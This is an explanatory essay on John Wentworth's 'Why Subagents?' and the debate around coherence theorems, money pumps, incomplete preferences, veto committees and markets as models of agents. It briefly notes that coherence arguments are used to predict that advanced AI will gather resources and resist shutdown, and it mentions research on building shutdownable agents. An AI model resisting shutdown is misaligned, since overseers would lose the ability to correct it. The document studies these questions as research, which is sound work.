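# Wentworth's "Why Subagents?": committees and markets of utility maximizers as models of agents

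## Coherence arguments and preferences with gaps

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, published the essay *Why Subagents?* on the forum LessWrong on 1 August 2019. It examines a standard model of an agent in economics and decision theory, in which the agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Wentworth argued that a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function, and that a group of utility maximizers is a better model of such a system than a single one.

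The idea came from a puzzle about finance, which Wentworth recalled in a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. According to the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. By a family of results called coherence theorems, a trading system from which nobody can extract money is an expected utility maximizer. Together, these textbook claims imply that the world's financial markets have a utility function. Wentworth went looking for it and instead found a result from economics showing that, in general, markets don't have one.

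If that is right, something is wrong with the second claim, or at least with the way people use it.

### The argument and the money pump

The usual form of the claim is a coherence argument, and the version that matters most in AI safety has three steps:

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that some other available one beats in a respect the agent cares about and at least matches in all the others.
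2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. People care about the conclusion because they often infer other claims from it, for instance that such agents will tend to gather resources and resist being shut down.

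The intuitive support for step 1 is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards even though its preferences allow each trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an old example about academic jobs. A candidate in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences are circular: assistant over full (much better pay), associate over assistant (more prestige for slightly less money), and full over associate (the same reason).

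Now suppose the candidate holds the full professorship, and the dean charges a penny per exchange. The candidate pays a penny to move to the assistant post, another to move to the associate post, and a third to move back to the full professorship. The candidate has the job they started with and three pennies less. Nothing stops the dean from starting again. (Gustafsson's dean is greedier, and takes $20 a time.)

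This version fails against a candidate who can see all three offers coming, because they will work backwards. They know that once they hold the associate post, they will pay to return to the full professorship. The second trade therefore leads from the assistant post to the full professorship minus some pennies, and they prefer the assistant post to that. So they stop after one trade, having paid a penny for something they wanted. Gustafsson accepts this and builds more elaborate pumps that work even on agents with foresight. He also concludes that a pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew the whole schedule of offers in advance, since losing money to someone better informed is not evidence about those preferences. Everyone in the later dispute follows this rule.

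Three pizza toppings can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that any of the six would keep an agent from paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping it started with. The question is whether an agent must have some complete ranking to avoid losses.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes to have a utility function in this sense. Call a gamble over outcomes a lottery (a certain outcome counts as a lottery too). By their theorem, an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

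- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y after someone mixes the same chance of the same third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it.

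Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three, but only something close to one for continuity. Bales illustrates this with an agent that violates continuity in a certain way. It would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of a bad outcome, a penny to escape a 1% risk, a penny to escape a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This behaviour is strange but involves no guaranteed loss, so Bales concludes that step 1 of the coherence argument already fails here, or at least lacks support.

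The coherence arguments depend mostly on completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, his other pumps lose that premise.

### Indifference and gaps

Completeness can seem to follow from the fact that an agent offered two options has to do something. If it always takes X, it appears to prefer X. If it sometimes takes X and sometimes the other option, it appears to be indifferent, which seems to leave no room for a gap in its preferences.

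An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, uses a test to distinguish such a gap from indifference. If two pots each hold ten dollars, you have no preference between them. If a dollar is added to one pot, you prefer that pot, and if a dollar is taken out, you prefer the other. You are indifferent between the original pots because every slight improvement ("sweetening") or worsening ("souring") of either one would give you a preference.

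You may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you may well still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If so, you were never indifferent between the two, but had a gap in your preferences.

Let A and B be two options, and let A− be a slightly worse version of A. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−.

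A large enough improvement can outweigh a gap. As a commenter under Thornley's post pointed out, someone who can't rank an apple against a banana will still swap the apple for the banana plus $10,000. Gustafsson observes that relabelling an ordinary utility maximizer's indifferences as "gaps", without changing what it would choose, would make it no easier to exploit. Completeness therefore has practical content only because gaps are insensitive to small changes.

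### The pump for completeness

An exploiter seems able to take advantage of that same insensitivity. Gustafsson credits the following pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. In the egg and album example, the pump consists of two offers, and the agent knows about both from the start.

The agent holds the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange for both. The agent has no preference either way, so it might accept. The same person then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent again has no preference, so it might accept this trade too. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with only the egg, when it could have kept the dollar as well by declining to trade.

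The agent might take the loss but need not, because at each offer its preferences permit the step toward it without requiring that step. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing. If the agent takes the album and then declines the second offer, it keeps the album, which it ranks neither above nor below what it had. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the swindle implausible, since the would-be exploiter may just end up having traded away an album. In the cyclic pump, by contrast, the candidate wanted to make every trade.

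Reversing the offers creates a separate problem. The agent now starts with only the egg. It can trade the egg for the album and, if it does, can then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. An agent that trades only when it strictly prefers what it would get is safe in the original pump, because it refuses the first offer and keeps its dollar. Here it also refuses the first offer, so it misses a free dollar that it knew it could get.

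An agent can do badly by taking a sure loss or by passing up a sure gain. Thornley's definition of a dominated strategy covers both, and so does a remark of Yudkowsky's that Thornley quotes, about learning to pump money from an agent or "present it with money that it would pass up". The word "exploitable" suggests only the first. An agent that never loses anything may still pass up a sure gain, and whether that counts as a failure of coherence matters a great deal for Wentworth's proposal. The agent in his 2019 post is, more or less, one that trades only on a strict preference.

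Gustafsson does not rest his case on the non-forcing pump. He builds a longer one that he regards as forcing. Give the agent the egg and two dollars, and four offers in sequence, where accepting any of the first three ends the game:

1. Give up one dollar, keeping the egg and the other dollar.
2. Give up both dollars, keeping the egg.
3. Swap everything for the album and a dollar.
4. Swap everything for the album alone.

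An agent that refuses all four offers keeps everything, but an agent that reasons backwards and cautiously pays a dollar at the first offer to end the game. At the fourth offer it has a preference gap, so it might end up with the album alone. Refusing the third offer therefore risks something worse than the album and a dollar, with no prospect of anything it prefers to them, so it would accept. That makes the second offer a choice between the bare egg and the album with a dollar. It has a gap there too, so it might take the bare egg. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with the bare egg, with no prospect of anything it prefers to the egg and a dollar, so it accepts.

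The reasoning needs a premise that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: how rational a choice is depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. He defends it on the grounds that a forgone option is a sunk cost, which is reasonable as a view about rationality. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about machines, so it needs a different premise, that advanced agents will *in fact* ignore what they have turned down. An agent might instead refuse to settle for anything worse than an option it has already declined. It would then never accept the bare album at the fourth offer, because it has just declined the album with a dollar. Since it is in no danger of ending up with the bare album that way, it has no reason to be cautious at the start.

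Opinion is split on this. Bales, who is interested in predicting how AI systems will behave, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds, though he does not defend this view at length. Thornley seems right on the narrower point that the premise is an empirical claim about future agents and needs more support than the observation that sunk costs cannot be recovered.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

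Money-pump arguments rest on premises that one can doubt. A theorem would provide firmer support, and writers on AI had long said that such theorems exist. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none implies step 1.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the clearest case. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not involve trades, losses or dominated strategies. To conclude that an agent that avoids losses maximizes expected utility, one would first have to show that avoiding losses forces the agent to obey the axioms, which is the claim in dispute.

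The Complete Class Theorem comes closer, because it does connect domination to expected utility. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do given each possible observation. A policy is not strictly dominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley explained in the comments where the proof needs this assumption. The proof represents each policy as a list of utilities, one per circumstance, then finds a plane that separates the achievable lists from those that would dominate the agent's own. The probabilities come from that plane. Without completeness there are no utilities to list, so the proof can't construct the plane or derive probabilities from it.

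Some readers thought this was a dispute over a label. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected that the theorems are real and plainly bear on whether agents are coherent. Thornley was willing to give up the label. He meant to deny the weak claim that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer follows a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation, which no theorem on the list implies. According to Thornley, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed about the Complete Class Theorem but thought it harmless that people left out the assumption. That seems too generous, since completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

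Yudkowsky answered in the comments by supplying the missing pieces himself. For transitivity, he gave the three-penny cycle. For completeness, he said that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them "in whatever direction is most useful for completing money-pump cycles", and that an agent with no preference could hardly object. In his view, these arguments and the Complete Class Theorem together make a coherence theorem.

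The first of Thornley's two replies was that the cycle shows only that preferences must not loop, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without creating a loop. Another commenter built a money pump for that agent. The agent chooses between A and C, and if it picks C, it is charged a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. But an agent that knows the offers in advance can see that picking C means getting A minus two pennies, so it takes A at the start.

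The second reply is that an agent with no preference between two goods doesn't have to trade one away whenever someone asks. It can refuse, and it can decide when to refuse based on what it has already given up. Yudkowsky's trader needs the agent to accept every trade, and a gap in its preferences doesn't guarantee that.

Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. He said the same reasoning would let someone point to a rock and claim that no theorem applies to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock does fit the theorems, as something indifferent between all options. Yudkowsky wanted an example of a powerful agent with a gap in its preferences, a description of what it does from one choice to the next, and a demonstration that nothing dominates it. Wentworth's 2019 post had already described an agent with gaps this concretely, as a committee in which every member has a veto.

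## How a committee with vetoes represents gaps and history

*Why Subagents?* describes an agent that chooses among pizzas. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain, and it likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse. Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph, with arrows from plain to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. The agent prefers pizza B to pizza A exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to B. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom, so the agent's preferences have a gap there.

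The graph contains no loops, and Wentworth calls any such preferences consistent. One can therefore list the pizzas so that every arrow points forward (computer scientists call this topological sorting) and number them by position: plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both 3. Wentworth calls this numbering a weak utility function, because whenever the agent prefers one pizza to another, the preferred pizza has the higher number. He knew of no standard term, but economists use "Richter-Peleg representation", which Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, define as a function that gives preferred options higher numbers and gives equal numbers to options between which the agent is indifferent.

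These numbers contain a ranking that the agent lacks. If mushroom has 2 and pepperoni has 1, an ordinary utility maximizer would swap pepperoni for mushroom, but this agent won't. The opposite numbering fits the arrows just as well. Wentworth argues that some systems have a real tendency to stay put, rather than a hidden ranking that outsiders don't know.

### Two members and twelve trades

His example of such a system is a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. Give its two members these utilities:

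| Pizza | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

A member vetoes any trade that would lower its utility, and the committee makes every trade that nobody vetoes. Four pizzas allow twelve trades. Both members approve the five that follow the arrows, which go from plain to any other pizza and from either single topping to the pizza with both. Both members veto the reverse of those five. The first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore makes only the five approved trades, which are the same ones the agent would make.

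The veto rule also distinguishes gaps from indifference. If two pizzas had the same utility for each member, the committee would swap them freely in either direction. When there is a gap between them, the committee refuses both swaps, even if one pizza is slightly improved. For example, the first member would still veto trading pepperoni, with a utility of 2, for a better mushroom pizza with a utility of 1.1.

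No series of trades can money-pump this committee. Each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off, so no member can end up worse off than they started. The committee can still pass up a sure gain, which is why Wentworth withdrew part of his claim in 2023.

The committee's preferences do not determine everything it does. A commenter asked which topping the agent would pick if it had neither and was offered either one. Both members would approve either topping. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure.

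### Why such a committee exists

Wentworth says that a committee can represent any consistent preferences, with a finite number of members if the number of options is finite. This is because, when the agent can't compare two options X and Y, no path connects them in the preference graph, so one can add an arrow between them in either direction without creating a loop. Sorting the two resulting graphs gives two complete rankings that respect all the agent's preferences but disagree about X and Y.

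Repeating this for every incomparable pair produces a set of rankings, each of which becomes a member of the committee. All the members share the agent's preferences, but at least two disagree wherever the agent has a gap, so at least one member vetoes a trade in either direction.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that such rankings exist even for infinite sets of options. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, used his result to prove that every partial order consists of the comparisons on which some collection of complete rankings agree. They defined the dimension of the order as the smallest number of rankings needed, and Wentworth uses the same definition. For the four pizzas, the dimension is two. Baker, Fishburn and Roberts (1970), in *Partial Orders of Dimension 2, Interval Orders, and Interval Graphs*, presented their work on order dimension as relevant to measuring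 preferences and to generalizing one-dimensional utility.

A committee may need many members. Dushnik and Miller constructed an order for every possible dimension, and their construction can be illustrated with pizzas. Suppose there are ten toppings, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and more. Consider the ten pizzas with a single topping and the ten that lack a single topping. The agent can't compare the olive pizza with the pizza that has everything except olives, so some member must rank the olive pizza higher. That member can't also rank the onion pizza above everything-but-onions. They would then rank olive above everything-but-olives, everything-but-olives above onion (because it contains onions), onion above everything-but-onions, and everything-but-onions above olive (because it contains olives), which is a loop. The same holds for any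 two toppings, so each topping needs its own member, and these twenty pizzas need a committee of ten.

T. Hiraguchi proved that the dimension never exceeds the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable options, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set*. The dimension is often far below this limit. For example, an agent might care about two goods and be unable to compare bundles when one has more of the first good and the other has more of the second. It may face infinitely many mutually incomparable bundles and still need only two members.

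A commenter under Wentworth's post worried that an agent could need more subagents than there are atoms in the world. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so this could happen if order dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Another commenter replied that human preferences are nothing like a random partial order, since people care about a limited number of features of the world.

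The construction also requires preferences to be transitive, not just free of loops. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, as in Thornley's reply to Yudkowsky. No veto committee can behave this way, because if no member objects to moving from C to B or from B to A, no member can object to moving straight from C to A. Gorno and Monteiro give the same pattern as an example of preferences that are not transitive but still have a weak utility function, which assigns 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C.

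Wentworth avoids the problem by defining preference through paths. A path from C to B and another from B to A make a path from C to A, so his definition makes preferences transitive. But an agent whose preferences aren't transitive can also avoid losses if it knows the offers in advance. His conclusion that a committee can represent any inexploitable system with deterministic preferences is therefore a little too strong.

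### Committees that choose between gambles

So far, every option has had a certain outcome. Wentworth conjectured that when outcomes are uncertain, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers (members who also hold probabilities and update them on evidence) can represent an inexploitable system whose preferences depend on its history. In 2019 he called this "a wide-open problem" and said he had not started working on it.

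In economics, Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) had already developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does without completeness. As Gorno and Monteiro describe it, Aumann found conditions under which a weak utility function exists for gambles and takes the form of an expected utility. This function has the same fault as the pizza numbers: it ranks gambles that the agent doesn't rank.

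Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, found the equivalent of the committee. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, and the set of prizes satisfies a technical condition that every finite set meets. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q if and only if

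E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes the general idea, with or without gambles, as well established.

With gambles, the sizes of the members' utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the pizza committee has a pepperoni pizza, and someone offers to swap it for one that is equally likely to be plain or have both toppings. The gamble is worth 1.5 to each member. Pepperoni is worth 1 to the second member, who approves the swap, but 2 to the first, who vetoes it. If the chance of getting both toppings rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 2.1 to each member and the committee accepts.

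The theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which a commenter pointed out under Wentworth's post, covers part of his conjecture. Its lotteries have fixed probabilities, so the committee members never disagree about how likely anything is. It also assumes the independence axiom, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the avoidance of losses. It does not deal with history.

Incomplete preferences don't determine what an agent does when it has no preference between two options. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, addressed this with an assumption called inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. He was right to treat inertia as a separate assumption, because an agent with no preference between two options could just as well flip a coin. Bewley dropped completeness from a theory in which probabilities come from the agent's preferences.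 In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), he set out to make inertia precise and to defend it as rational. Wentworth's agent, which keeps the topping it has, follows much the same rule.

### Splitting states to record history

Wentworth interprets a gap as staying put mainly because this lets him represent path dependence. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict if the model has only one state for each city.

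Wentworth solves this by splitting New York into two states that look the same from outside, New York via DC and New York via Philadelphia. A traveller who came via Philadelphia moves on to Boston, while one who came via DC stays. The traveller can't move from one New York state to the other, so Wentworth says the traveller has no preference between them.

For this to work, the arrows have to represent moves that the traveller can make. If they represented comparisons, New York via DC would beat Boston, and Boston would beat New York via Philadelphia. Transitivity would then rank the two New Yorks, and the gap would disappear. If the arrows represent moves, there is no arrow from Boston to New York via DC, because someone who travels from Boston to New York hasn't come from DC. Two members are enough to represent the traveller, with these rankings from worst to best:

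- New York via Philadelphia, Boston, New York via DC
- New York via DC, New York via Philadelphia, Boston

Both approve the move from New York via Philadelphia to Boston, and the first vetoes leaving New York via DC.

The general method is to split a state whenever the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there, and to repeat this until they no longer do. The number of states can grow quickly. One commenter proposed an agent that goes off each topping as soon as it has it, and then prefers any topping it hasn't tried. Wentworth replied that a committee can represent this agent if there is a state for every combination of the current topping and the set of toppings already tried. Four toppings then give 32 states, not counting the start. (He added that a better model of this particular agent would have it learning what it likes.)

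Splitting states by memory also weakens the link between loops and losses. Another commenter suggested that an agent could safely have circular preferences if it noticed the loop and stopped. Wentworth answered that a committee can represent such an agent. Its memory is part of its state and changes on each lap, so it has no true cycle. That is correct, but the agent may have paid for a full lap before it noticed. Once states include memory, the absence of loops shows only that losses must eventually stop.

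### A market whose owners matter

Wentworth most wanted to explain financial markets, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. In the AXRP interview he described a market that starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and, after some trading with outsiders, holds 150 of each. Depending on which trades led there, the market might then be willing to trade two shares for one or one for one. If the trades enriched people who like Apple, Apple shares will be worth more.

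He had no numerical example ready, but a market with two traders and two goods can provide one. Suppose a trader owns p peppers and m mushrooms. Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m), and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m). Since log₁₀₀ of a number is half its log₁₀, doubling her peppers adds twice as much to Alice's utility as doubling her mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob.

Alice and Bob together own 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. An outsider offers them 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If one of them owns nearly everything, that person decides. If it is Alice, the market accepts, because her utility would rise from 6.93 to 7.08. If it is Bob, the market refuses, because his utility would fall from 6.69 to 6.54. For small trades, a mushroom is worth 1.5 peppers in Alice's market and 6 in Bob's. No utility function of the total holdings can produce both decisions, because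 the totals are the same in each market.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are equally rich, so a mushroom trades for 3 peppers. Alice has two thirds of the peppers and one third of the mushrooms, and Bob has the rest. If they accept the offer and divide the new stock in the same proportions, Alice gains 0.15 and Bob loses 0.15. Alice can't make up Bob's loss without ending up worse off than she began, because these proportions already maximize the sum of their utilities. Giving him a larger share would lower her utility by more than it raised his. The market therefore refuses the offer. If it already held 120,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms, divided in the same proportions, it would refuse the reverse trade for the same reason, so it has a gap between the two stocks.

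When the members of Wentworth's committee are traders, the committee is a market. It accepts an outside offer if the result can be shared out so that no trader is worse off. If the goods stay the same, the market never moves from the distribution of wealth Bob prefers to the one Alice prefers, because Bob would veto the change.

The example begins with different owners, so it shows that the distribution of wealth matters but not how trading would change it. Wentworth suggests a way in a reply under the post. If an outsider offers the market $5,000 for five Apple shares, any combination of the traders who hold shares can supply them, and those traders can split the money in many proportions. The same visible trade can therefore lead to different distributions of wealth among the traders.

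A commenter asked why a model should leave internal state out of the preferences just because it is hard to observe. Wentworth replied that he counts the distribution of wealth as internal because the market can't choose it, not because it is hidden, since outsiders can see much of it.

### The representative agent in economics

Wentworth says economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a representative agent as a single utility maximizer whose choices match the combined choices of a varied group. Macroeconomic models often assume that such an agent exists, and Kirman argues that the assumption is unjustified.

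In the 1950s W. M. Gorman worked out when the total demand for each good depends only on a group's total wealth, however that wealth is divided. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, states the condition in terms of the highest utility that consumer i can reach with wealth wᵢ at prices p. For every consumer it must have the form

vᵢ(p, wᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)wᵢ,

with the same b(p) for everyone. In practice, an extra dollar must go on the same goods no matter who receives it. Alice and Bob fail this test, because Alice spends two thirds of any extra wealth on peppers and Bob spends one third. Moving three dollars from Bob to Alice raises the market's spending on peppers by a dollar.

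Kirman mentions that a market would also have a representative if each person divided their spending between goods in the same way however rich they were, and everyone's share of total income stayed fixed. Alice and Bob meet the first condition, so their market would have a representative if their shares never changed. The obstacle in their case is therefore the shifting distribution of wealth that Wentworth identified. Kirman also reports that, in general, a group of ordinary utility maximizers may choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a single such maximizer would not do.

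Even where a representative exists, it can prefer one situation to another while every individual prefers the second, as in an example by Michael Jerison that Kirman describes. A veto committee can't do this, because it never prefers anything that makes a member worse off.

A reader commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, the 2023 post in which Wentworth and Lorell revised the argument, objected that Wentworth was using "representative agent" in an unusual sense. The reader was 90% sure that in economics the term means that a market's preferences resemble those of a typical individual, and that it doesn't concern whether the market has a complete ranking. Some economists do use it roughly that way. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative to have the same kind of utility function as the people it represents, and they prove that common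 kinds, including logarithmic ones, fail this test. But Oyama says that a representative consumer exists if some complete and transitive ranking accounts for the group's demand, which is close to what Wentworth meant.

The objection is stronger against Wentworth's use of the literature. Gorman's and Kirman's results concern what a group buys at given prices and incomes. They support the claim that a market need not act like one utility maximizer, but they don't establish that the trades a market will accept depend on how it reached its current holdings. Wentworth relies on his own argument about wealth for that claim.

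## Contracts that complete preferences, and rules that make them unnecessary

A veto committee never takes a sure loss, but it can pass up a sure gain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought competent traders would not let this happen. He and Wentworth argued about it using the market of Alice and Bob.

Suppose this market receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would be back where he started. She could then give him one pepper, and each would have one more than they started with.

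Wentworth objected that a group has no common scale for weighing one member's loss against another's gain. Doubling all the numbers in Alice's utility function leaves her preferences the same but changes the sum of her utility and Bob's. Soares agreed that utilities alone don't determine how to share a gain, and said one also needs other information, such as what each person considers fair.

Alice and Bob can both benefit from a contract even if they can't pay each other. Suppose they will get one of two offers, with equal probability: Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Without a contract, whoever stands to lose the dollar would veto the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an even chance of gaining $1,000,000 or losing $1.

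Wentworth conceded much of this, but he doubted that the pancreas and the thalamus would make side deals over the body's energy. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. They still disagreed about which kind of system was the better guide to advanced AI.

### A contract over pizza

Wentworth and David Lorell turned Soares's objection into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, published on 22 June 2023. Wentworth had written in *Why Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences does not necessarily follow a dominated strategy, but he now said Soares had convinced him this was wrong. He returned to the question because Thornley had proposed using such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops that approach further.

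In their example, John and David share a pizza and each has a veto. Both like cheese least and sausage best, and these are their utilities for the other toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't compare either of these with anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, where a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The lack of preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is of this kind, because it remains when either one is slightly improved. No utility function can represent this pattern, because the lack of preference can't be treated as indifference.

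In the original set-up, the pair gets a few chances to swap its pizza for a random one, but the arithmetic is easier with two fixed offers. Suppose the pair starts with either mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability. It can trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so the pair keeps its starting pizza. John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2.

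Before the offers come, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the first trade, and David gives up his veto over the second if a coin lands heads. Any mushroom pizza is then traded for anchovy, and half the time the anchovy is traded for pepperoni. The chance of ending up with anchovy is still one half, but the alternative is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility rises to 2 and David's to 2.5, a gain of 0.5 each.

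The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so John and David both gain however strongly they feel about anchovy. With these utilities, other contracts would also work. If David gives way with probability q, John's expected utility is 1 + 2q and David's is 3 − q, so both gain for any q between ¼ and 1. John wants a high q and David a low one, so they still have to bargain.

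In the general case, John gives way with probability p and David with probability q. The chance of ending with anchovy rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. If anchovy is more common with both set to 1 than it was without a contract, reducing p to zero would make it less common than it was without one, so some value of p in between leaves the chance unchanged. If anchovy is less common with both set to 1, the same reasoning gives a value of q.

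A commenter noticed that this contract can waste opportunities. If the pepperoni offer comes three times as often as the anchovy offer, David gives way only a third of the time. So when each offer comes once, a pair with a mushroom pizza gets to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, because if any contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences, an agent with such preferences is following a dominated strategy.

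### From no strong incompleteness to a utility function

The other half of the argument is that a system without strong incompleteness has a utility function. Suppose the system has no preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X. It must have some preference between Y and Z, because otherwise it couldn't compare Y with either X or Z, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then also prefer Y to X. So it prefers Z to Y.

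The options therefore fall into groups. The system has no preference between options in the same group, and it prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. For example, if David's coin lands tails, the pair prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so those two get the same number.

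This is only a ranking of outcomes, which is weaker than expected utility maximization. A commenter suspected that contracts might make preferences complete but violate the independence axiom, and Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into independence much. The worry is reasonable because people who bargain may prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome for certain, which an expected utility maximizer never does.

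### Conditions for a contract

John and David also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Suppose David is sure that the pepperoni offer will come, while John thinks it has a one in five chance. John expects to gain little in return for giving up his veto, and David expects to lose out often by giving up his. With the utilities above, no values of p and q leave both expecting to gain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, since people who disagree about probabilities can gain by betting with each other.

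If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return. In another commenter's example, John is in prison and David is dead. The pair would prefer John to be free and David dead, but cannot compare either situation with one in which John is dead and David is alive. A contract like the pizza one would have to bring David back to life. A third commenter pointed out that irreversibility matters here only because it makes the probability of the necessary trades zero. In that case, Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows only that completing the preferences does no harm.

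Contracts can also be hard to arrange, and the parties may have reasons to lie. David could get a lower q by exaggerating how much he dislikes giving up anchovy. A commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Wentworth and Lorell treat a breakdown in bargaining as an exception, but it may be common among people with private information.

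### Complete markets

The post's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", connects it to older work in economics. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every contingency, including which offers an outsider will make. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with weights that depend on their wealth. In 1982 George Constantinides used this idea to show that a complete market has the same prices as an economy with a single suitably chosen consumer.

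In the market of Alice and Bob, suppose the two are equally rich and together own 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. An outsider is equally likely to offer them 62,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms, or 21,000 mushrooms in exchange for 30,000 peppers. If each can veto a trade, they refuse both offers. If they kept the same shares of each good, the first would raise Alice's utility by 0.158 and lower Bob's by 0.147, and, as with the earlier offer, she can't compensate him for his loss. The second would raise Bob's utility and lower Alice's, and he can't compensate her either.

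If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes and to keep the same shares, each gains slightly in expectation. The sum of their utilities then depends only on the market's total stock, and rises whenever the number of peppers times the number of mushrooms rises. A market that follows this rule is a single utility maximizer. If Alice had been richer when they signed, her utility would have had a larger weight and the rule would have been different. The contract therefore removes path dependence only after they sign it.

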